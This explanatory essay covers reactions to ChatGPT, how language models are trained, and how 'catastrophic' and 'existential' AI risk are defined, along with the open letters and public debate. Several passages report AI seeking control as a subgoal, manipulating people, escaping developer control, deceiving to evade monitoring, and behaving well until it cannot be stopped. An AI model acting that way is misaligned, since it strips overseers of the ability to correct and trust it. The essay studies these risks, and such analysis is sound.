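# Expert reactions to ChatGPT and the debate over whether AI risk is catastrophic or existential

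## ChatGPT and the first reactions to it

ChatGPT is a chatbot, a computer program that replies to typed messages in ordinary language. The American company OpenAI released it on November 30, 2022. Within months, linguists, writers, economists, investors and computer scientists were publicly debating how such programs would affect work, schooling and politics, and whether their successors might endanger humanity. Some feared a catastrophe, meaning very large harm from which humanity could recover, while others feared an existential catastrophe, in which humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its prospects. Many people thought both fears were silly. Much of the disagreement was about what the underlying software was actually doing.

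### How ChatGPT works

A large language model, an AI system trained to predict text, runs behind that window. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham et al., 2025) describes such a model as a function that takes a string of words and returns a probability for every word that could come next, written P(next word | all the words so far). Given "The capital of France is", a well-trained model puts most of the probability on "Paris". The software picks a word according to those probabilities, adds it to the string and runs the function again, writing the answer one word at a time. (Strictly, the units are tokens, chunks of text that average about three-quarters of an English word.) Billions of adjustable numbers, called the model's weights, determine what the function returns.

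Developers usually set a model's weights in two stages. In pre-training, they run the model on an enormous body of text to predict each next word, and adjust the weights slightly to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. The weights come to capture whatever regularities improve the predictions, including those of grammar and geography, without anyone entering them by hand. At this point the model is useful for little except continuing a text, so a second stage, post-training, turns it into something that answers people.

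OpenAI (2022) described its version of post-training when it announced ChatGPT. Human trainers first wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and the model learned to imitate them. Trainers then ranked several of the model's answers to the same message, and OpenAI used the rankings to build a second model that scores answers roughly as the trainers would. Finally, the chatbot generated answers, the second model scored them, and an algorithm adjusted the chatbot's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers call this method reinforcement learning from human feedback.

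OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT sometimes wrote "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers" and gave three reasons why the problem was hard to fix. The reinforcement stage had no source of truth to check answers against. Training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions that it could answer correctly. Finally, the trainers who wrote the sample conversations drew on information the model may lack, so imitating them can teach it to sound sure when it has no basis for an answer.

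ChatGPT involved little new technology. OpenAI had used almost the same methods for an earlier model, InstructGPT, and the GPT-3.5 series from which it made ChatGPT had finished training in early 2022. The conversational format and free access were new. To show what the format added, OpenAI's announcement compared the two models' answers to a question about Christopher Columbus coming to the US in 2015. InstructGPT's answer accepted the premise and described how excited he was to visit, while ChatGPT's pointed out that he had died in 1506.

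More than a million people had registered by December 5. UBS, a bank, estimated that 100 million people used the service in January 2023, which made it the fastest-growing consumer application in history, according to Reuters' *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (2023). Chatterji and colleagues, most of whom worked for OpenAI, used the company's own logs to count more than 100 million weekly users after one year, almost 350 million after two, and more than 700 million by the end of July 2025. The last figure equals nearly a tenth of the world's adults, though the true share is slightly lower because some people hold two accounts. By early December 2026 the weekly figure had passed 1.2 billion, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*.

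Most earlier AI products did a single job, such as translating a page or recommending a film, but people used ChatGPT for many different tasks. In a sample of about 1.1 million conversations from 2024 and 2025, Chatterji and colleagues found that practical advice, looking things up and writing made up nearly 80% of use. Tutoring and teaching accounted for about a tenth of messages, and computer programming for only 4.2%. By June 2025, 73% of messages were unrelated to paid work.

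OpenAI released a stronger language model, GPT-4, in the middle of March 2023, and Google opened its rival chatbot Bard to the public a week later. BigDATAwire's *Bill Gates Says the Age of AI Has Begun* (2023) called that half of the month a whirlwind. In mid-2022, Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, had challenged OpenAI to train a model that could pass the Advanced Placement biology exam, a college-level test for American high-school students. He expected this to take two or three years. By September, Gates recalled in *The Age of AI has Begun*, the model had answered 59 of 60 multiple-choice questions correctly and earned the top grade.

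Results like that brought three older research terms into the newspapers. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all of it. Alignment is the task of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. One approach is to train the system on human feedback, but this can fail. In a minor, harmless case, ChatGPT became long-winded because its trainers preferred longer answers, which looked more thorough to them.

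### The case that it was not intelligent

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang gave the doubters their best-known analogy. *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (Chiang, 2023) begins with a photocopier error. In 2013 a German construction company noticed that its Xerox machine had made a sharp but incorrect copy of a floor plan. Three rooms of 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres were all labelled 14.13. To save space, the copier stored a single image for patches that looked alike, and the three labels were similar enough to be stored as one.

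Chiang argued that a language model treats the text of the web in a similar way. It keeps the statistical regularities, discards the exact wording, and fills the gaps with whatever is plausible, much as a JPEG file approximates a photograph. On this view, invented facts, or "hallucinations", are an expected result of compression. Chiang also argued that people are so impressed because the program rephrases its material, which makes it look like a student who has understood the lesson. If it answered with word-for-word quotations, it would look like a search engine.

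Chiang himself raised the obvious objection to his analogy, which is that the best way to compress something is to understand it. A program compressing a file of a million worked sums would save the most space by finding the rules of arithmetic and storing a calculator instead. Language models might do the same for economics or physics. Chiang's evidence that they don't came from GPT-3, an OpenAI model older than the one behind ChatGPT. It almost always added and subtracted two-digit numbers correctly but was right only 10% of the time with five-digit numbers, apparently because it failed to carry the one. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because one older model's failure to find the rule leaves open whether a better model would. Chiang also said the analogy would no longer hold if models could write text good enough to train new models on.

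The linguist Noam Chomsky and two co-authors thought that no improvement of this kind would help. *The False Promise of ChatGPT* (Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull 2023), published in the New York Times on March 8, called the program "a lumbering statistical engine for pattern matching" and contrasted it with a child, who works out the grammar of a language from very little data. They held that machine learning can predict but not explain. The statement that an apple will fall when the hand opens is a prediction, while the statement that it would not have fallen but for gravity is an explanation, because it also covers cases that never occur. They added that humans can acquire only certain kinds of grammar, whereas a program learns humanly impossible languages just as easily, and can learn that the earth is flat as readily as that it is round. They argued that a system that cannot distinguish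 the possible from the impossible cannot explain why things are as they are.

Children do learn differently from ChatGPT, but Chomsky and colleagues gave much less support for their further claim that such a program can never explain anything. They predicted that it might misread "John is too stubborn to talk to" as meaning that John refuses to talk to people, but they did not report testing the sentence. Their main evidence was a conversation in which ChatGPT would not take a side on whether it would be moral to make Mars habitable. They read the evasion as "moral indifference born of unintelligence". Yet they also wrote that the programmers had restricted what ChatGPT could contribute to controversial discussions. If so, the evasion is evidence about a company's choices in post-training and only weak evidence about what a language model can do.

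### The case for large benefits

In an essay published within two weeks of Chomsky's, Gates took nearly the opposite view of the same defects. Chatbots gave wrong answers to maths problems and recommended hotels that did not exist, but he saw no fundamental limit behind these faults and expected developers to largely fix them in less than two years. He had seen two demonstrations in his lifetime that he considered revolutionary, one of the graphical user interface, with its windows and icons, in 1980 and one of the new models.

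Gates reasoned that much work in sales, customer service and document handling requires decisions but not continuous learning, and that companies already have training materials and records of good and bad work from which an AI could learn those jobs. In poor countries, where many people never see a doctor, AI could make health workers more productive and help patients judge whether they need treatment. About five million children under five die each year, and Gates could hardly imagine a better use of the technology than saving some of them. He also hoped for software that adapts maths lessons to each pupil. He thought these benefits would not come about by themselves, because markets tend to neglect the poorest, and he wanted governments and philanthropists to steer the technology's development. Gates thought AI could run out of control, but considered the Issue "no more urgent today than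 it was before", because the recent breakthroughs had not brought machines with goals of their own substantially closer. He expected superintelligence to arrive eventually, though it might take a decade or a century.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen dismissed even that much worry in *Why AI Will Save the World*, published on June 6 (Andreessen, 2023). He argued that human intelligence improves almost every outcome people care about, from health to income to creative work, and that because AI adds to the supply of intelligence, almost everything should get better. He predicted that every child would have an endlessly patient tutor and every scientist a tireless assistant, and that wars would kill fewer people because commanders would make fewer blunders.

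Andreessen explained the widespread fear of AI with a story that economists tell about the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s. "Baptists" backed the ban because they sincerely believed that drink was ruining society, while "bootleggers" backed it because they made money from illegal sales. In AI, he argued, sincere worriers give cover to company bosses who want regulation that shuts out competitors. He called the fear of machines killing everyone a category error, because software has not gone through the evolution that gave animals a drive to survive, and so has no wants. He also asked the worriers for a testable hypothesis, what would show them to be wrong, and how anyone would know that danger was near.

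The last question is a good one, but the rest of the essay has weaknesses. The critic Alan Jacobs noted in an annotated copy that intelligence has also produced weapons. He also noticed that Andreessen describes the technology inconsistently, as "infinitely compassionate" when discussing its benefits and as no more alive than a toaster when discussing its dangers. The argument from motives also applies to Andreessen, who invests in AI start-ups, as Guzman (2023) pointed out in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world’*.

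### The case for alarm

Geoffrey Hinton was harder to dismiss as an outsider or an opportunist. He had worked since the 1970s on neural networks, the layered mathematical models used to build systems like ChatGPT, and had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for that work. He had been at Google since 2013, when it bought his small company for $44 million. On May 1, 2023, the New York Times reported that he had left. *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google* (Prakash, 2023) reports that he regretted his life's work and consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have." He had no complaint about Google. He left, he explained in a tweet reproduced in TheMilSource's *Why did Geoffrey Hinton, aka the “Godfather of AI,” leave Google?* (2023), so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company.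 His age, 75, was also a reason.

Some of his worries were immediate. He feared that easily made fake text and images could leave ordinary people unable to tell what is true, and that AI might take over more than the drudgery in people's jobs. He also could not see how to keep the tools from "bad actors". He had not signed that spring's open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful systems, but he thought companies should not scale up further until they understood whether they could control the result.

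What had changed was his estimate of the machines. He told an interviewer that he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether they would become more intelligent than people, a remark that Fortune (2023) picked up. He had long supposed that general-purpose AI was 20 to 50 years off; by March 2023 he was saying 20 years or less. Two days after the Times article he gave his reasons at a conference, and Brown, in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, recorded them. Language models have far fewer connections than a human brain, yet they hold perhaps a thousand times as much knowledge. They also share it in a way that people cannot. Many copies of one model can run on different machines, and what one copy learns, all can have, whereas a physicist who wants to pass on quantum mechanics faces years of teaching. (The sharing happens when developers update the weights,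 not while people chat, but the contrast holds.)

Hinton also worried about control. He expected that someone would eventually give AI systems the ability to set their own subgoals, the intermediate aims that serve a larger task, and that a capable system would find that gaining more control is useful for almost any task. It could also learn to manipulate people from everything that humans have written on the subject. This argument bears directly on Andreessen's toaster comparison because it does not depend on AI having a survival instinct or an inner life. A person supplies the goal, and the system seeks control as a means to it. Andreessen's essay came five weeks later and linked to the news of Hinton's departure, but it did not address this point when it declared that software cannot want anything. Hinton had no remedy. He said that stopping development might be rational, but that competition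 between companies, and between the US and China, made it unlikely. His one hopeful thought was that a takeover by machines would be bad for everyone, which ought to make cooperation possible.

### Capabilities by December 2026

Several of the 2023 claims about what these systems cannot do no longer hold, most clearly those about mathematics. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, which is a gold-medal score. The contest requires full written proofs, so a model that does well there can do far more than carry the one, and its success is hard to reconcile with the claim that such programs cannot tell the possible from the impossible. Gates was right that maths errors were not a fundamental limit. Chiang's condition for dropping the blurry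 JPEG comparison has also been met, at least in post-training, where developers now routinely train models on model-written answers that have been graded by another model or checked against the known solution. Gates's remark that AI does not control the physical world is also out of date. In March 2025 Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics, a model that takes in camera images and plain-language instructions and directs a robot's movements. Models also work unaided for long stretches. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in March 2025 that the best model it had tried succeeded half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person about an hour, and that this length had been doubling about every seven months. It has kept growing since. The 2023 objection about children has held up best, since a language model still needs vastly more text than any child hears.

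## What separates a catastrophic risk from an existential one

People who agree about what AI can do may still disagree about the worst harm it could cause, partly because they use "catastrophic" and "existential" differently. Writers who define both terms usually reserve "existential" for catastrophes from which recovery is impossible. They agree much less about how many people must die for an event to count as a catastrophe.

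### Where catastrophe begins

California's SB 53, which became law on September 29, 2025, sets a very low bar for catastrophic risk from frontier models, the most capable AI models existing at a given time. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), in AGORA's database of AI laws, defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage or loss, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; act without meaningful human oversight to commit a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or escape the control of its developer or user. A chatbot whose bad medical advice killed 51 people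 in separate incidents would not qualify. An earlier version of the bill, summarised in a California State Assembly committee analysis, set the threshold at 100 people.

Researchers who study global disasters set a much higher threshold. *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008) uses its title phrase loosely, for anything that might seriously damage human well-being across the globe. An earthquake that killed 10,000 people or did $10 billion of damage would be too small. An influenza pandemic that killed 10 million or cost $10 trillion would count, even if some region escaped unharmed. Bostrom and Cirkovic deliberately left the range between these examples vague, but Baum (2009), in a review of the book, gave the definition as roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion and upwards. Even by the higher figure, history contains many global catastrophes. The book's partial list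 includes the Taiping Rebellion, the Spanish flu, both world wars and the famine of China's Great Leap Forward.

Forecasters need thresholds that someone can later check by counting. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people estimated the chances of various disasters. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports that it defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of all humans within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population below 5,000. The Spanish flu would not have counted as a catastrophe under this definition, since it killed perhaps 50 to 100 million of the roughly 1.8 billion people then alive, or 3% to 6%.

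| Definition | Deaths needed | Share of 8.2 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, "catastrophic risk" | more than 50, counting serious injuries | 0.0000006% |
| Bostrom and Cirkovic, "global catastrophe" | somewhere between 10,000 and 10 million | 0.0001% to 0.1% |
| Tournament, "catastrophic risk" | more than 820 million within five years | 10% |
| Tournament, "extinction risk" | all but fewer than 5,000 people | over 99.9999% |

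The word "catastrophic" covers death tolls from 50 to 820 million, a factor of about 16 million, or just over seven orders of magnitude (powers of ten). Human extinction would be only one order of magnitude above the top of that range.

None of these definitions of catastrophe sets an upper limit, so an event that killed everyone would satisfy all of them. Bostrom and Cirkovic explicitly treat existential risks as a subset of global catastrophic ones, but other authors keep the two separate. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a chapter of an AI safety textbook, reserves "catastrophic" for harms that reach about 10% of the world's population but allow eventual recovery. It counts people affected rather than people killed, and its examples include mass unemployment and AI surveillance of hundreds of millions. A 10% threshold can therefore mean 820 million deaths in one source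 and 820 million people out of work in another.

### Extinction, collapse and dystopia

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave "existential risk" its standard meaning in 2002. In the definition he and Ćirković used in 2008, an existential risk threatens to wipe out "Earth-originating intelligent life" or to permanently and drastically reduce its quality of life compared with what would otherwise have been possible. They charted risks by scope, from one person to all future generations, and by intensity, from barely noticeable to "terminal". Losing one hair ranks lowest on both scales, and existential risks rank highest on both.

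Bostrom's 2013 definition covers premature extinction and the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential for desirable future development. The words "premature" and "desirable" were not in the 2002 definition. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points out that humanity will die out eventually whatever it does, if only because the universe will one day run out of usable energy, so only early extinction can be the catastrophe. The definition also needs "desirable" because a civilisation could be rich, powerful and long-lived and still be a terrible place to live.

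If AI systems killed every human and carried on, "Earth-originating intelligent life" would still exist. Greaves accepts this and argues that, from an impartial point of view, replacement need not be a catastrophe if the successors also have the intelligence and the capacity to feel that make human lives matter. Replacement by unfeeling machines might not be a catastrophe either, if they went on to create great numbers of other beings with good lives. Plenty of people will find this view repellent, and for them "human extinction" is the better phrase.

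Toby Ord, also a philosopher, reworked the definition in *The Precipice* (2020). He calls an existential catastrophe the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and describes three ways it could happen:

- **Extinction.** No humans are left.
- **Unrecoverable collapse.** People survive but lose civilisation for good. Greaves gives the example of a nuclear war or pandemic that leaves a much smaller population at subsistence level, where advanced technology never returns.
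- **Unrecoverable dystopia.** Civilisation survives in a bad form that nobody can change. Rulers might impose it, for instance by using advanced technology to hold the whole world permanently. Ord adds that people might also drift into such a world without anyone wanting it, or choose it because their values are mistaken.

Extinction may not be the worst outcome. Bostrom and Cirkovic note that many theories of value allow for conditions worse than death, such as permanent slavery or mind control.

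Ord's definition and the tournament's classify some outcomes differently. If only a million people survived and they could never again do more than subsist, Ord would call it an existential catastrophe. In the tournament, it would have counted as a catastrophe but not as extinction, since a million is well above 5,000. A world dictatorship that took power without many deaths would not have counted as either in the tournament. A decline over several decades would not have counted either, if no five-year period was deadly enough.

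The weak point in Ord's definition is permanence, which nobody can observe. Greaves imagines an observer just after a dictatorship has taken over the world. If an existential catastrophe is an event that actually destroys most of the value of the future, the observer cannot know whether one has happened, because the regime might yet fall. Under this definition, helping a stranger across the road could also be an existential catastrophe, if it led through a long chain of accidents to a dictatorship a century later. Greaves suggests it may be more natural to define the term by expected value, which weights the value of each possible future by its probability. The takeover then counts from the moment it makes a good future very unlikely, even if the regime later falls, and helping the stranger never counts. This seems right to me as a matter of usage, but it means that calling something "existential"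 is always partly a forecast.

### Parfit's comparison and its critics

Suppose that 8.2 billion people are alive and face two dangers. One is a 10% chance of an event that kills a tenth of them, and the other is a 1% chance of extinction. The expected number of deaths, which is the probability multiplied by the death toll, is the same for both:

10% × 820 million = 82 million

1% × 8.2 billion = 82 million

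Someone who cares only about the number of deaths should fear catastrophic and existential risks equally. The distinction matters only if something besides the deaths counts, such as the people who would have lived later.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit made the classic case for counting the people whom extinction would prevent from being born. He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He held that the difference between the two wars was very much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though he thought most people would say the opposite. The first war would account for most of the deaths, since it would now kill about 8.1 billion people and leave about 82 million alive. But those survivors could eventually rebuild. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old, and the Earth may stay habitable for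 another billion years, so extinction could cut off nearly all of human history. It would take away the happiness of everyone who would have lived and whatever they would have achieved in science, art and moral understanding.

His argument breaks the tie between the two dangers. If there are 100 million births a year, somewhat fewer than today, and humanity lasts another 10,000 years, a trillion people will be born. A 1% chance of losing them is an expected loss of 10 billion lives, about 120 times the 82 million. Losing a tenth of humanity would cause no comparable loss of future lives, provided that the population recovers quickly.

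How much of this to accept depends "very sensitively," as Bostrom and Cirkovic put it, on how much weight we give possible future people. On a strict person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. People who are never born lose nothing, so the two dangers are again equally bad. Parfit also pointed out a serious problem with this view. Large policies change who meets whom, and so who is born. If a policy ruins the climate of the year 2300, the people living then would not have existed without it, so it is hard to explain on this view what was wrong with the policy. Looser versions avoid some of this problem, but Greaves finds it unclear what they imply about extinction.

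Other critics doubt that extinction would be bad overall. People who put preventing suffering far ahead of creating happiness may regret extinction less, and some writers think humans harm other animals so much that the world would be better without us. Greaves observes that the idea of an existential catastrophe is still useful to these people, because most of them would dread a permanent totalitarian regime. However, they cannot use extinction as the standard for how bad an event must be to count as one.

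Another objection is that, even if future people count, there may be fewer of them than assumed above. Suppose that every century carries the same probability *r* of extinction. If humanity survives the present century, it can expect (1 − *r*)/*r* more. With *r* at 1%, that is 99 centuries, close to the 10,000 years assumed above. With *r* at 20%, it is only four centuries, or 40 billion people, and a 1% chance of losing them is an expected loss of 400 million lives. Counting present deaths as well, extinction still comes out worse than the loss of a tenth of humanity, but by a factor of about six instead of more than 100. The philosopher David Thorstad has stressed the awkward consequence that the more dangerous someone thinks the future is, the less there is to gain by surviving this century. Parfit's conclusion is strongest for people who make the substantial prediction that humanity is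 passing through a short dangerous period and will be much safer afterwards.

Even people who reject Parfit's argument have reason to take extinction seriously. A 1% chance of it means 82 million expected deaths, more than ten times the nearly 7 million recorded from Covid-19 by mid-2023.

### Loose usage and the philosophical sense

Few people in the public debate keep to these distinctions. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) found that both sides use the terms interchangeably. Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher who warns about the technology, appears to treat "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat" as synonyms in a single article. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere and objects to the focus on existential risk, conflates "existential threats" with "doomsday scenarios" and "long-term risks". In *Unmasking AI*, Joy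 Buolamwini, another critic of that focus, moves between lethal weapons, individual deaths and structural violence without marking the changes.

Confusing catastrophic risk with existential risk leads to mistakes. Evidence that a chatbot can help someone make a dangerous pathogen supports the claim that AI could cause mass death, but it takes more argument to show that AI could cause human extinction. A critic who shows that extinction is far-fetched has not shown that a disaster killing 50 million people is also far-fetched.

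Swoboda and colleagues propose that "existential risk" should primarily mean the risk of human extinction, since that is what people arguing about AI mostly discuss. This would make the term clearer and closer to its everyday meaning, but it would exclude the cases Ord added, which may be among the likelier ones with AI. For example, a government might use AI to make itself impossible to overthrow, or AI systems might take over all important decisions while leaving people alive. Greaves has some sympathy with the complaint that such outcomes are not obviously about existence. She replies that people would then need another word for the wider group, because analysts worry at least as much about the outcomes other than extinction. A simpler solution is to write "extinction" when that is the intended meaning and let "existential" keep the broader meaning it already has in philosophy.

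The philosopher Nir Eisikovits gave "existential" another meaning in a 2023 Scientific American essay, *AI Is an Existential Threat*. He feared that AI would wear away abilities and experiences that people consider essential to being human. He thought fears of an AI apocalypse were overblown. AI was nowhere near able to do damage on the scale of Covid-19 or nuclear weapons, he argued, because existing systems performed specific tasks and could not work out the intermediate steps of a large plan. That argument is dated now that AI systems plan and carry out long software projects, but his worry about losing human abilities and experiences does not depend on it.

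He gave three examples. People constantly judge whom to hire, who should get a loan or what to watch, and they are likely to get worse at making these judgements as they hand more of them to algorithms. People also value lucky encounters with a place, a person or a pastime, and recommendation software is built to replace luck with prediction. Finally, if ChatGPT ends writing assignments in universities, teachers lose one of their main ways to teach critical thinking.

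The example of judgement is the most persuasive, since most skills fade without practice, though the essay contains no measurements. But Eisikovits also wrote that the human species will survive such losses, and he did not argue that they would be irreversible. They would be existential in Ord's sense only if they were both drastic and permanent. Grey and Segerie describe a related danger they call "ikigai risks", after a Japanese word for a purpose in life. They imagine people who are safe and comfortable but aimless, because machines are better at everything that used to give their lives meaning. Unlike the people Eisikovits describes, these people could keep all their abilities and still find little point in using them.

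### What depends on the word

Definitions affect priorities. A government that counted expected deaths would spend equally on two dangers with 82 million expected deaths each, if prevention cost the same, while one that counted future generations would put most of the money into preventing extinction. Definitions can also make people look further apart than they are. *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) reports that two groups whose estimates of extinction from AI by 2100 differed 250-fold gave probabilities of 40% and 30% for a wider set of disasters over the next 1,000 years, though the longer period partly explains the smaller gap.

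In law, the choice between "catastrophic" and "existential" affects what developers must do. Under California's SB 53, developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use, normally every three months. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models. Had legislators written "existential", a company could have argued that a model able to help kill a million people fell outside these duties. The low threshold therefore makes sense in a statute, though it is too low for ranking threats to civilisation.

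The distinction matters most for whether people can learn from failure. After a plane crash, investigators look for the cause and engineers change the design. Societies can do something similar after a pandemic or a war, though only after terrible loss. Bostrom and Cirkovic argue that this approach doesn't work for existential risks, because even one such disaster is too many, so people have to act before anything has gone wrong. That is uncomfortable for scientists as well as politicians, since it means spending money on an event that has never happened and that no past record can confirm.

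Smaller failures may still give warning. SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Some incidents count even if nobody is hurt. For example, developers must report a model that uses deception to get around their monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. These reports can help prevent an existential catastrophe if it would resemble the smaller failures, but they would help much less against an AI system that behaved well until nobody could stop it.

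## The open letters and the charge that extinction warnings distract

Between March 2023 and July 2026, people worried about advanced AI signed four mass statements. The signatories included Turing Award winners and a British prince, and the statements ranged from requesting a six-month pause to making no specific request. Since the first letter, critics have argued that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI is already doing and benefits the companies that build it.

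### What the statements asked for

The first statement was *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology. It is dated March 22 and was released about a week later. It called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Outsiders were to be able to verify the pause, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. During the pause, labs and independent experts were to write shared safety rules strict enough to make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Other AI research could continue. The letter also asked for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks on AI-generated media, legal liability for harm, and public money for safety research.

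By May 5 the letter had 27,565 signatures, including those of Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the economist Daron Acemoglu. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute's staff wrote the text with advice from Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and others, and the remaining signatories first saw it when someone asked them to sign. The institute conceded there that some signatories did not fully agree with the letter, and that people had maliciously added false names. As a precedent it cited the decision by scientists to halt some recombinant DNA experiments until a 1975 conference at Asilomar agreed on rules. Those scientists were halting their own work, but few signatories of the pause letter trained large models, so signing committed them to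 very little, and the labs that did train them carried on.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been warning about superhuman AI for two decades, refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. His reply in Time magazine, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (Yudkowsky, 2023), granted that a six-month pause would be better than nothing. But he thought that making superhuman AI safe could take at least half as long as the 60-plus years researchers had needed to get from the first idea of AI to the systems of 2023, and that nobody would survive a failed first attempt. He therefore wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for militaries, and a cap on computing power that would fall as algorithms improved. He argued that governments should be willing to bomb a data centre that broke the ban, and to run some risk of nuclear war to enforce it.

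This plan applies Parfit's comparison, since survivors could rebuild after a nuclear war but not after extinction. On the Effective Altruism Forum, in a discussion also titled *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, one reader called the plan reasonable for someone more than 99% sure of doom but "absolutely insane" for anyone who, like this reader, put the chance below 20%. Another pointed out that Israel had bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 without starting a war, and a third replied that neither country had nuclear weapons. By Parfit's weighting, though, even a 20% chance of extinction would justify some risk of nuclear war. It is harder to say whether the threat of bombing would stop the training runs or only lead to war.

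The Center for AI Safety released the second mass statement, the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, on May 30, 2023. It declared that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people had signed by the time Goudarzi (2023) reported on it that day. They included Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Of these, only Bengio had been among the prominent names on the pause letter. Bill Gates also signed, although in March he had considered the danger of AI running out of control no more urgent than before. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that no leader from Meta had signed and that the center had confirmed the signatures by email or personal contact.

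The centre kept the statement short so that people could acknowledge the most severe risks without having to agree on anything else, but this meant that signing it committed nobody to a policy. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) objected that executives who believed their current or next systems might kill everyone should shut their data centres and hand everything over to governments. Public support is also hard to interpret, because people could agree with the statement without saying what they would give up. In July 2023, 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with its exact wording, as did about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

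The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute released on October 22, 2025, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is both broad scientific consensus that this can be done "safely and controllably" and strong public support. It defined superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks, a somewhat lower bar than the usual one. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) named Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, among the signatories. The Future of Life Institute counted more than 15,000 signatures on the first day, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* later put the total above 50,000.

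The statement did not specify who would judge whether scientists had reached consensus or who would enforce the ban. Russell, who signed it, denied that it was a ban in the usual sense. In a comment in Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, he described it as a requirement for adequate safety measures. The institute also published a poll in which 64% of Americans thought superintelligence should wait until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the current unregulated development. Its president, Max Tegmark, concluded that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". That overstates the result, because someone can dislike the lack of regulation without wanting to stop the race. The 64% figure is the relevant one for the statement.

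The last of the four, *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), came from inside the industry. Its 1,171 signatories are employees of frontier AI companies, including Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They wrote that AI companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for people to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and legal tools needed to "deliberately pace" such development.

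These employees asked for a way to slow their own work, but they did not ask anyone to use it yet. Some went further in personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that humanity must coordinate to slow the race if it is to survive, and John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wanted labs to start designing the mechanisms for doing so without waiting for the US government. Like the earlier signatories, those who signed this request took on no obligation.

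### The resignation of Jacob Coxon

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving the industry. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He thought their safety work was inadequate under such competitive pressure, though Stanciuc (2026) stressed in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that he did not dismiss it as fake. He argued that researchers could see the danger but kept going because they expected a rival to move faster if they stopped. He also thought that private companies should not decide alone whether to build such systems.

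Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day that Coxon was correct. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He also said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Senator Bernie Sanders, who had proposed a ban on superintelligence, called senators to a briefing on the dangers.

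People in the field had heard such numbers for years, and Hinton and Amodei had both given comparable ones in public. Axios attributed the shock to differences in how people interpret probabilities. Inside a lab, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, but people outside may think of a plane with a one-in-ten chance of crashing, which almost nobody would board. The lab usage is a poor defence, because an engineer that unsure about an aircraft would not let it take off.

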